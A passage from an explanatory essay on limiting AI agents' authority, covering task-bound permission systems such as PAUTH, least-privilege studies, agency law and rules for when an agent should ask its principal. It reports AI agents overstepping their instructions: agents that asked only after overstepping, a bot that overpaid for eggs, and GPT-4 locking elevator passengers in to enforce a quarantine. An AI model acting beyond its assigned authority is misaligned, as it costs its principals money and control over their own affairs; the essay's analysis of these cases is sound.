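3. When a service returns a value, such as an account balance, it signs the value together with a record of where it came from.
4. When the agent makes a call, the service that receives it checks the signatures, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the call. If they differ, it asks the user.

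In the researchers' example, a user wants to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase account if she owes more than $1,000. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs the report, so Chase expects a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay anyone else, Chase asks the user about that payment.

Citi's own system supplies a credit card balance, but someone has to read an invoice to find Maria's $92. PAUTH treats whatever a language model reads in a document as unpredictable, so no amount would match automatically, and her bank would ask her to approve the payment. The agent could avoid this by reading the invoice first and proposing a fuller request, "pay $92 to the power company", for her to confirm and sign. The bank would then have a precise instruction to enforce, but it would not know whether $92 was the amount on the invoice. Maria would have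 to check that herself.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAUTH on 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing a payee or skipping a condition. They took 95 of the tasks from AgentDojo, a set of security tests, and wrote the other five. Many of the AgentDojo tasks left out details, so the researchers also wrote versions that included them. For example, one original task was to "check and update" the rent payment, and the new version gave the amount, $1,200. PAUTH accepted all 100 tasks when the details were included. With the original wording, it accepted 71 and referred the other 29, all from AgentDojo, to the user. It stopped all 634 wrong calls with either wording.

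The perfect score applies only to tasks the researchers had made unambiguous, and they acknowledge that these favor the system. The 29 referrals are a better guide to ordinary use, where nobody edits the request first. But a referral is a fairly mild failure, because without PAUTH a user who wanted the same protection would have to check every call, and 26 of the tasks needed five or more calls.

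Few studies report both how often a system allows an action it should block and how often it blocks a legitimate one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that researchers almost always leave out the second figure. Without it, a system that refused everything would look perfectly secure. The table gives both rates where researchers measured them.

| Design | Tasks | Legitimate work blocked | Unneeded access or action allowed |
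|---|---|---|---|
| Noyan's small classifier | 100 | 21% of tasks lacked a permission | 23% of tasks had an extra permission |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in the same test | 100 | 11% of tasks lacked a permission | 42% of tasks had an extra permission |
| Conseca | 20 | 12.0 tasks completed, against 14.0 without limits | No overall rate; it stopped one kind of unwanted forwarding |
| PAUTH, original wording | 100 | 29% of tasks referred to the user | None of 634 calls |
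| PAUTH, complete wording | 100 | None | None of 634 calls |

The rows are not directly comparable because Noyan counted broad permissions, while Sharma and colleagues counted individual calls with their exact details. The designers of each system also ran its test.

### Where limits on the task break down

Some needs appear only after the work has begun. Maria's invoice might turn out to be a link to the power company's website, so the agent needs a browser and a login that nobody thought to grant. A system that fixes permissions in advance will stop the agent there. Letting the agent ask for more permissions solves this problem, but someone then has to judge each request during the work, which raises the same questions about scope. Permissions may also need to shrink. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading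 agent allowed to trade freely on the assumption that markets were calm. If markets become turbulent, that permission may no longer be justified, even though neither the agent nor its task has changed.

A vague request causes a different problem, because the principal may not have decided what she wants. If Maria had written "sort out my bills", no system could tell from those words whether to pay, dispute or file them. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and point out, correctly, that OAuth grants too much even when the request is clear. That is a good reason to replace OAuth scopes, but a limit derived from the words of a request cannot be more definite than those words, so PAUTH needs either clear requests or users willing to answer questions.

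An agent can also use a permitted tool for a purpose nobody assigned. Maria's agent may need to search her inbox for the invoice, and the same search tool could find a letter from her doctor. *SkillScope* points out that an action can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another. Rules about the details of a call help when those details reveal its purpose, as a payee or an amount does. They help much less with reading, because a call to open an email looks the same whether the agent is looking for an invoice or is curious about the sender. Permission to use a tool also doesn't mean the agent needed it. As *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) notes, a tool that edits one record and a tool that edits the whole database may both finish the job.

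The hardest problem is that any automatic limit depends on how someone describes the task. Maria's request can accurately be described as making one payment, dealing with a household bill, or managing her money, just as "infection" and "infection at work" were both accurate in the OSHA case. The classifier has to choose one description, and if it chose "household bills", the agent could pay the gas company too.

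Noyan's experiment mostly avoided this difficulty. Independent experts who relabeled his tasks agreed almost perfectly with the original labels, scoring 0.967 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. But they had only 15 permissions to choose from. Disagreement about Maria's task would mostly be about how to draw up the list, for instance whether "make payments" should be one permission or many.

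Even when people agree on the task, there may be no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. For 3.2% of the Google tasks and about 30% to 33% of those on Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to its online services, more than one set was sufficient and could not be reduced, and each set allowed different operations. For example, one set might let an agent open every message in the inbox, and another the attachments in every folder. Neither contains the other, so "least privilege" does not determine which to grant, and someone has to decide which excess access would matter less. Microsoft's ranking of permissions is little help, because it can give the same level to a permission that reaches 11 endpoints (the points where software can make a request) and one that reaches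 355.

*Trust Is Not a Score* cites a study in which leading models left out permissions a task needed and granted sensitive ones it did not need. A stricter setting reduces the number of unneeded permissions granted but causes more needed ones to be left out, as it did in Noyan's test.

### Whether it can work at scale

Sharma and colleagues think agents should get exactly the authority their task requires and keep none of it afterwards. The consensus report on AI safety that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced after a May 2026 meeting in Singapore similarly recommends giving agents the minimum permissions for the current task and changing them as the task changes. It advises developers to attach permissions to the task instead of to the agent's permanent identity. *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, recommends ending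 access as soon as the task ends.

Kanchi holds that organizations cannot set permissions this way at scale, because assignments change too often. Ibrahim and Li (2026), of Huawei's research center in Germany, write in *Overlaying Governance* that nobody can list every operation an agent should be allowed to perform. They would reuse a company's existing access rules and limit which files and systems the agent can reach, so that it might edit proposals but not budgets. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* adds that some agents exist for only seconds, which makes it impractical to set up an account for each one.

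The supporters' best reply is that nobody needs to write the lists by hand. Noyan argues that AI agents are the first workers whose access a company can feasibly limit task by task, because their tasks arrive as text that software can read. In PAUTH, translating a request cost an average of $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model. There is also some evidence, from a single case, that a model can learn to divide permissions sensibly. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a main agent that had to check a reported boundary change and gave parts of the job to three helpers, one for satellite images, one for survey data and one for the legal definition. After training, it gave each helper only the tools and folders for its own part, and it completed all five rounds of the task, compared with four before.

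The sceptics can cite two results from others' work. Noyan's measurement, the best available, failed its own standard, and El Helou and colleagues had difficulty with tasks that need many permissions. The sceptics' own evidence is thinner. Kanchi's experiments did not try narrower permissions, so they do not show how much work these would have taken or how often they would have failed. Ibrahim and Li state as a premise of their design, without testing it, that listing the operations is infeasible.

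Part of the disagreement disappears if we separate enforcing a limit from deciding what it should be. Enforcement is feasible. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), researchers wrote the permitted actions for each task by hand, and the service checked every request against them before acting. Kanchi's successful remedy was the same kind of check. But Kanchi doubts that a company can keep rewriting the permissions. PAUTH leaves that work to software at each service, though someone still has to make the request precise.

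How practical this is therefore depends a good deal on the task. Maria can state a payee and an amount in one sentence, and a mistake could cost her money, so her bank can reasonably insist on both. Ibrahim and Li's approach would protect her less well here, since an agent with access to her current account but not her savings could still send $499 to a stranger. But if she asked the agent to find her a cheaper electricity supplier, she could not say in advance which websites it should visit or which old bills it should read. For work like that, she could probably do no more beforehand than limit which accounts and folders it can open and require it to ask before signing a contract.

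## Letting the agent read the limits of its own task

When a principal can't say in advance what a job will require, as with the search for a cheaper electricity supplier, permissions leave a lot undecided, so the AI agent has to work out what the instruction covers. Brokers, lawyers and shop managers have always had to do the same for the people they act for, and over several centuries judges have developed rules for them, known as the law of agency. Here "agency" means one person acting for another, not a government body.

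### How human agents read instructions

An agent has express authority to do what the principal said and implied authority to do whatever else the job needs. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative 2006 summary of the American rules, extends an agent's authority to "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Noam Kolt explains in *Governing AI Agents* that under the Restatement an agent must also interpret instructions by reasonably inferring what the principal wants done.

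Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, illustrate this with a document that must be sent overnight. If the principal names no courier, the agent may choose one. Suppose the principal wants delivery by 10 a.m. for at most $100. The Postal Service charges $75 and UPS charges $95. An agent who has heard of recent problems with the mail can reasonably pay for UPS. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded their authority and may have to cover the extra $50.

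The test is what the agent could reasonably have understood at the time. It protects a person who made a sensible mistake, but not one who used a loosely worded instruction for some other purpose. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel on how people can use delegated power for more purposes than they are allowed to. She was writing about human agents in 1983, but the same gap exists between what an AI agent's permissions let it do and what it was assigned to do.

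Sometimes a human agent must go back and ask the principal. Kolt notes that a principal who has to answer questions gets less out of delegating. He suggests that developers might train AI agents to remain uncertain about what their principals want, which should make the agents more likely to ask.

These rules work for people partly because people can be penalized for breaking them. Riedl and Desai point out that software faces no such penalty. They expect training to help AI agents fill in the missing parts of a request, and existing safeguards in online shopping to catch many of the remaining mistakes. For instance, a card company will refuse a purchase above the user's credit limit, and a bank can often reverse a payment.

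Those safeguards suit large purchases better than small ones. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. A credit limit would not have stopped it. They add that a request for groceries may imply getting them at the best price, but that after a bird flu outbreak an agent has to choose between expensive eggs and no eggs. Banks also can't help when an agent sends a confidential email, because they can't reverse it.

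The companies that train the models give them some general guidance. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which Riedl and Desai discuss, ranked the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. This ranking settles which instruction prevails when two conflict, but not what "buy groceries" authorizes. Riedl and Desai also warn that it could let a platform secretly instruct a shopping agent to favor certain sellers, so that the user never hears about a cheaper offer. A human agent who did that would breach the duty of loyalty, which requires the agent to do everything in the job for the principal's benefit.

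### Powers that need express words

Older law was stricter about important powers. Justice Joseph Story wrote in his 1839 treatise that courts read formal documents such as powers of attorney narrowly. The agent had only the authority the document stated, plus whatever was "necessary and proper" to carry it out. Lawyers distinguished principal (main) powers from incidental powers, which were less important and served a main one. A document could grant incidental powers by implication but had to grant principal powers expressly.

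Ilan Wurman, a law professor, uses this rule to support the view that the major questions doctrine reflects how people normally read. According to Robe, Wurman offers it as one example of readers expecting important powers to be granted in clear language, and doesn't claim that it produced a binding rule for statutes.

Robe argues that it probably did. His main evidence is Dillon's Rule, under which nineteenth-century judges allowed towns and cities only the powers that the state legislature had expressly granted, powers incidental to those, and powers indispensable to the town's purposes. Judges resolved any reasonable doubt about whether a town had a power against the town. Robe compares Dillon's wording with Story's and finds the two virtually identical.

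The likeness is striking, but similar words don't prove that judges borrowed the rule, and Robe allows that they may not have. Two of the writers he relies on for federal and state agencies published their books in 1891 and 1905, a century after the founding. He also concedes that some of his evidence may support only a narrower practice, in which courts demanded clear words for particular kinds of power rather than for every important one.

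The narrower practice is also more useful for AI agents. Courts were especially slow to imply powers that could ruin the principal. In an 1815 Massachusetts case, a company had authorized its agent to buy and sell goods. The court would not infer that he could let subagents buy on credit. It thought this might be dangerous, and that it was unreasonable to put the company's whole interest in the hands of "a multitude of inferior agents". New York's highest court held in 1887 that an agent had an unstated power to sign promissory notes (written promises to pay) only if it was "practically indispensable" to the job. Later courts took a similar view of giving away the principal's property. An agent could therefore need express permission even for an act that would help with the task.

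This rule does not depend on the agent's expertise. A brilliant trader had no more right to borrow in his employer's name than a poor one, because the judges were concerned with what the employer stood to lose. That is useful for general AI models, because what a model can do is little guide to what it has been assigned to do. The courts also named particular powers, so a developer who lists the actions an AI agent must always ask about is following their approach. The 1815 case suggests including the transfer of access to another agent. Some AI agents can start other agents to help them, and one with access to a company's credit card should probably not pass that access on without permission.

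### Testing the babysitter example

Justice Barrett first used the example of the babysitter and the credit card in her concurrence in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), where the Supreme Court rejected the Education Secretary's plan to cancel student debt. She argued that ordinary people would read the parent's instruction more narrowly than its literal words. She counted acting outside an agency's usual field among the signs that it has exceeded its authority. But she still thought the plan was unlawful, even though she accepted that the Education Secretary had not gone entirely outside his usual field.

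*Major Questions, Common Sense?* (Tobia, Walters and Slocum, 2024) tested her claim about ordinary readers in a survey of roughly 500 people, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The researchers asked how reasonable people found various responses to the instruction "Use this credit card to make sure the kids have fun this weekend" and, separately, whether they thought a response broke the rule.

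People read the broad instruction broadly, even in situations where Barrett expected common sense to narrow it. They judged that the babysitter's authority extended beyond the most reasonable things she could do.

Tobia and colleagues also tested the related claim that readers find the same words less clear when more depends on them. In the usual example, you might say you know the bank opens on Saturday if you have a small check to deposit, but hesitate if the check is for $10,000 and must go in before Monday to prevent an overdraft. Some defenders of the major questions doctrine infer that judges should demand clearer words when the stakes are high. In the experiments, people's judgments of how clear a text was did not change with the stakes.

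One of Barrett's defenders, a contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy, thinks that a road trip with a night in a hotel would need express authorization, and that parents usually leave a babysitter fairly specific instructions. His own reaction is weak evidence against a survey. He also suggests that a full-time nanny might have more latitude than an occasional babysitter. This is a better point, because it means that the same words can grant more authority to someone with a standing role.

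Another reply is that Barrett was relying on the legal setting of a statute, which a survey about childcare cannot reproduce. That protects her view of statutes, but it means the babysitter example is no longer evidence for that view. The reply also doesn't help with AI agents, because a person who asks one to plan a weekend is not delegating lawmaking power.

For an AI agent, the gap between the two judgments matters more than who wins this argument. If people can think an action unreasonable and still deny that it broke the instruction, an agent that avoids only clear violations will do things its principal would not have chosen. Someone assigning blame afterwards can fairly ask whether the instruction was broken, but before acting, the agent should ask what the principal would want, as the Restatement requires of people. The survey may also overstate how generous readers are, since no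 respondent had to pay for the hotel.

### Three rules for when to ask

A developer could let an AI agent act whenever the instruction plausibly covers the action. The developer could instead have the agent ask first whenever acting is expected to do more harm than asking would. A third option, the closest to an expertise test, is to require express authorization for any action outside the task's field.

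Suppose an office manager tells an AI agent to book a venue for a staff dinner, and each question the agent asks takes $5 worth of her time. The example and its figures are invented.

| Action | Chance it is outside the task | Loss if it is | "Plausibly covered" rule | Expected-loss rule | "Another field" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a refundable deposit | 2% | $50 | Act | Act ($1 against $5) | Act |
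| Sign a contract with a $500 cancellation fee | 10% | $500 | Act | Ask ($50 against $5) | Act |
| Look up whether the venue may serve alcohol | 1% | $10 | Act | Act ($0.10 against $5) | Ask |

The "plausibly covered" rule is quick to apply and seldom requires the agent to interrupt its manager. But the agency cases show that a plausible reading is easy to find, and here the agent proposing to act also judges its own reading. *Chevron* gave government agencies similar freedom, but courts still checked whether their readings were reasonable.

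The expected-loss rule multiplies the chance that an action is outside the task by the damage that would follow. For the contract, that is 10% of $500, or $50. A question costs only $5, so the agent should ask. With a possible loss of $500, it should ask whenever its doubt exceeds 1%. If the cancellation fee were only $40, the expected loss would be $4 and the agent could sign. The old courts reasoned in much the same way about borrowing, tolerating less doubt when the principal could lose more.

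The weak point is that the agent has to estimate the doubt itself. If the true chance is 10% but the agent puts it at 0.5%, it calculates an expected loss of $2.50 and signs. An agent that has badly misread its task will often be confident, which may be why so many agents in AuthorizationBench asked only after they had overstepped.

The "another field" rule needs no estimate, but it gives two wrong answers in the table. It lets the agent sign the contract because contracts are a normal part of booking venues, though the agent would have to ask if the manager regards contracts as legal work. It also stops the agent from reading a licensing rule because that is law, whereas the Restatement would treat the licensing check as incidental to the booking. The rule makes more sense where leaving the field is itself dangerous, as when a hospital's billing agent could change a patient's treatment.

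The expected-loss rule also misses unauthorized actions that cause no loss. Suppose that while looking for emails about venues, the agent considers archiving the manager's old newsletters. If she would lose nothing, the expected loss is zero, and the rule never requires the agent to ask, even when the agent is certain that she has not authorized the change. She may well object, because it is her inbox and she wants to know what the agent will do in it. As Kolt describes it, human agents' duty to act only within their authority does not depend on any loss.

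A developer can deal with this by putting a price on the unauthorized act itself. At $100, a 10% chance that archiving is outside the task gives an expected cost of $10, so the agent asks. The expected cost of paying the deposit is now 2% of $150, or $3, so the agent can still pay it without asking. If the price is $300, that expected cost rises to 2% of $350, or $7, and the agent asks about the deposit too. Setting the price means deciding how much the manager values control over her own affairs compared with being left alone. The agent should not make this calculation if it already knows that she has not authorized something.

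Constant asking is expensive. Suppose an agent takes 100 small steps a day, each with a 1% chance of falling outside the task and causing a $20 loss. The expected loss is $20 a day, while asking about every step, at $5 a question, would cost $500 a day. Suppose also that after weeks of these trivial questions the manager approves nearly everything and catches only one wrong action in 20. Asking about the contract would then prevent an expected loss of only $2.50, so the question would no longer be worth its $5 cost.

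It would probably work best to require express permission for a short list of dangerous actions, however confident the agent is, and to use the expected-loss rule for everything else. The list would cover the cases where a confident misreading would do the most damage, and permission systems that researchers have already built could enforce it.

### Different models, different readings

Whichever rule a developer chooses, the AI agent receives it in words, and models don't always interpret the same words in the same way. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) describes a dialogue in which GPT-4 played an elevator operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or, through inaction, let them come to harm. An earlier passenger had mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus.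 When a couple asked for the lobby, the model decided to keep them locked in the elevator for their own safety. It later released them, reasoning that holding them longer might do more harm than good.

The model had gone from running an elevator to enforcing a quarantine, which is as clear a change of field as any in the agency cases. But the rule it was following didn't restrict it to any field, and arguably encouraged it to intervene.

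To measure how often readings differ, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic published in 2023, a list of principles for training its Claude models. Five openly available models then judged whether real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that responses should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of conversations. A single dissenter was enough to count as disagreement, which makes high rates easier to reach. None of the five was a leading commercial model, so today's best models may agree more often.

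The models also tended to read the rules broadly. That result is hard to apply to the scope of a task, because a broad reading restrains an agent when the rule is a prohibition but gives it more freedom when the rule is a permission. The experiment covered requirements for chatbot replies and did not test how models read a grant of authority.

He and his colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to tell the models how to interpret a rule, using 12 strategies adapted from legal practice, such as following the text closely or reading for the rule's purpose. They tested this on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. Models given no strategy disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five, though only a few strategies helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. A developer could similarly tell AI agents to read every grant of authority narrowly. The agents would be more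 consistent and would also ask more questions.

The second remedy was to rewrite the rules. One model proposed new wordings and another applied them under each of the 12 strategies, and the researchers looked for versions that produced little disagreement. One rule had required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version barred any response that would "promote or condone" them. Disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027, on a scale where zero means complete agreement.

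Most of the seven people who reviewed the rewritten rules saw no substantial change in meaning. But the meaning did change, because a model that once had to oppose cruelty can now say nothing about it, and some of the added clarity came from demanding less of the model. He et al. acknowledge that consistent readings may not match what the rule's author intended.

The office manager would face the same problem if she rewrote "stay within the task" as "do not sign any contract without asking me". Different models would probably agree on what the new rule means, but it would not stop her agent from sending the staff's medical diets to a dozen caterers.
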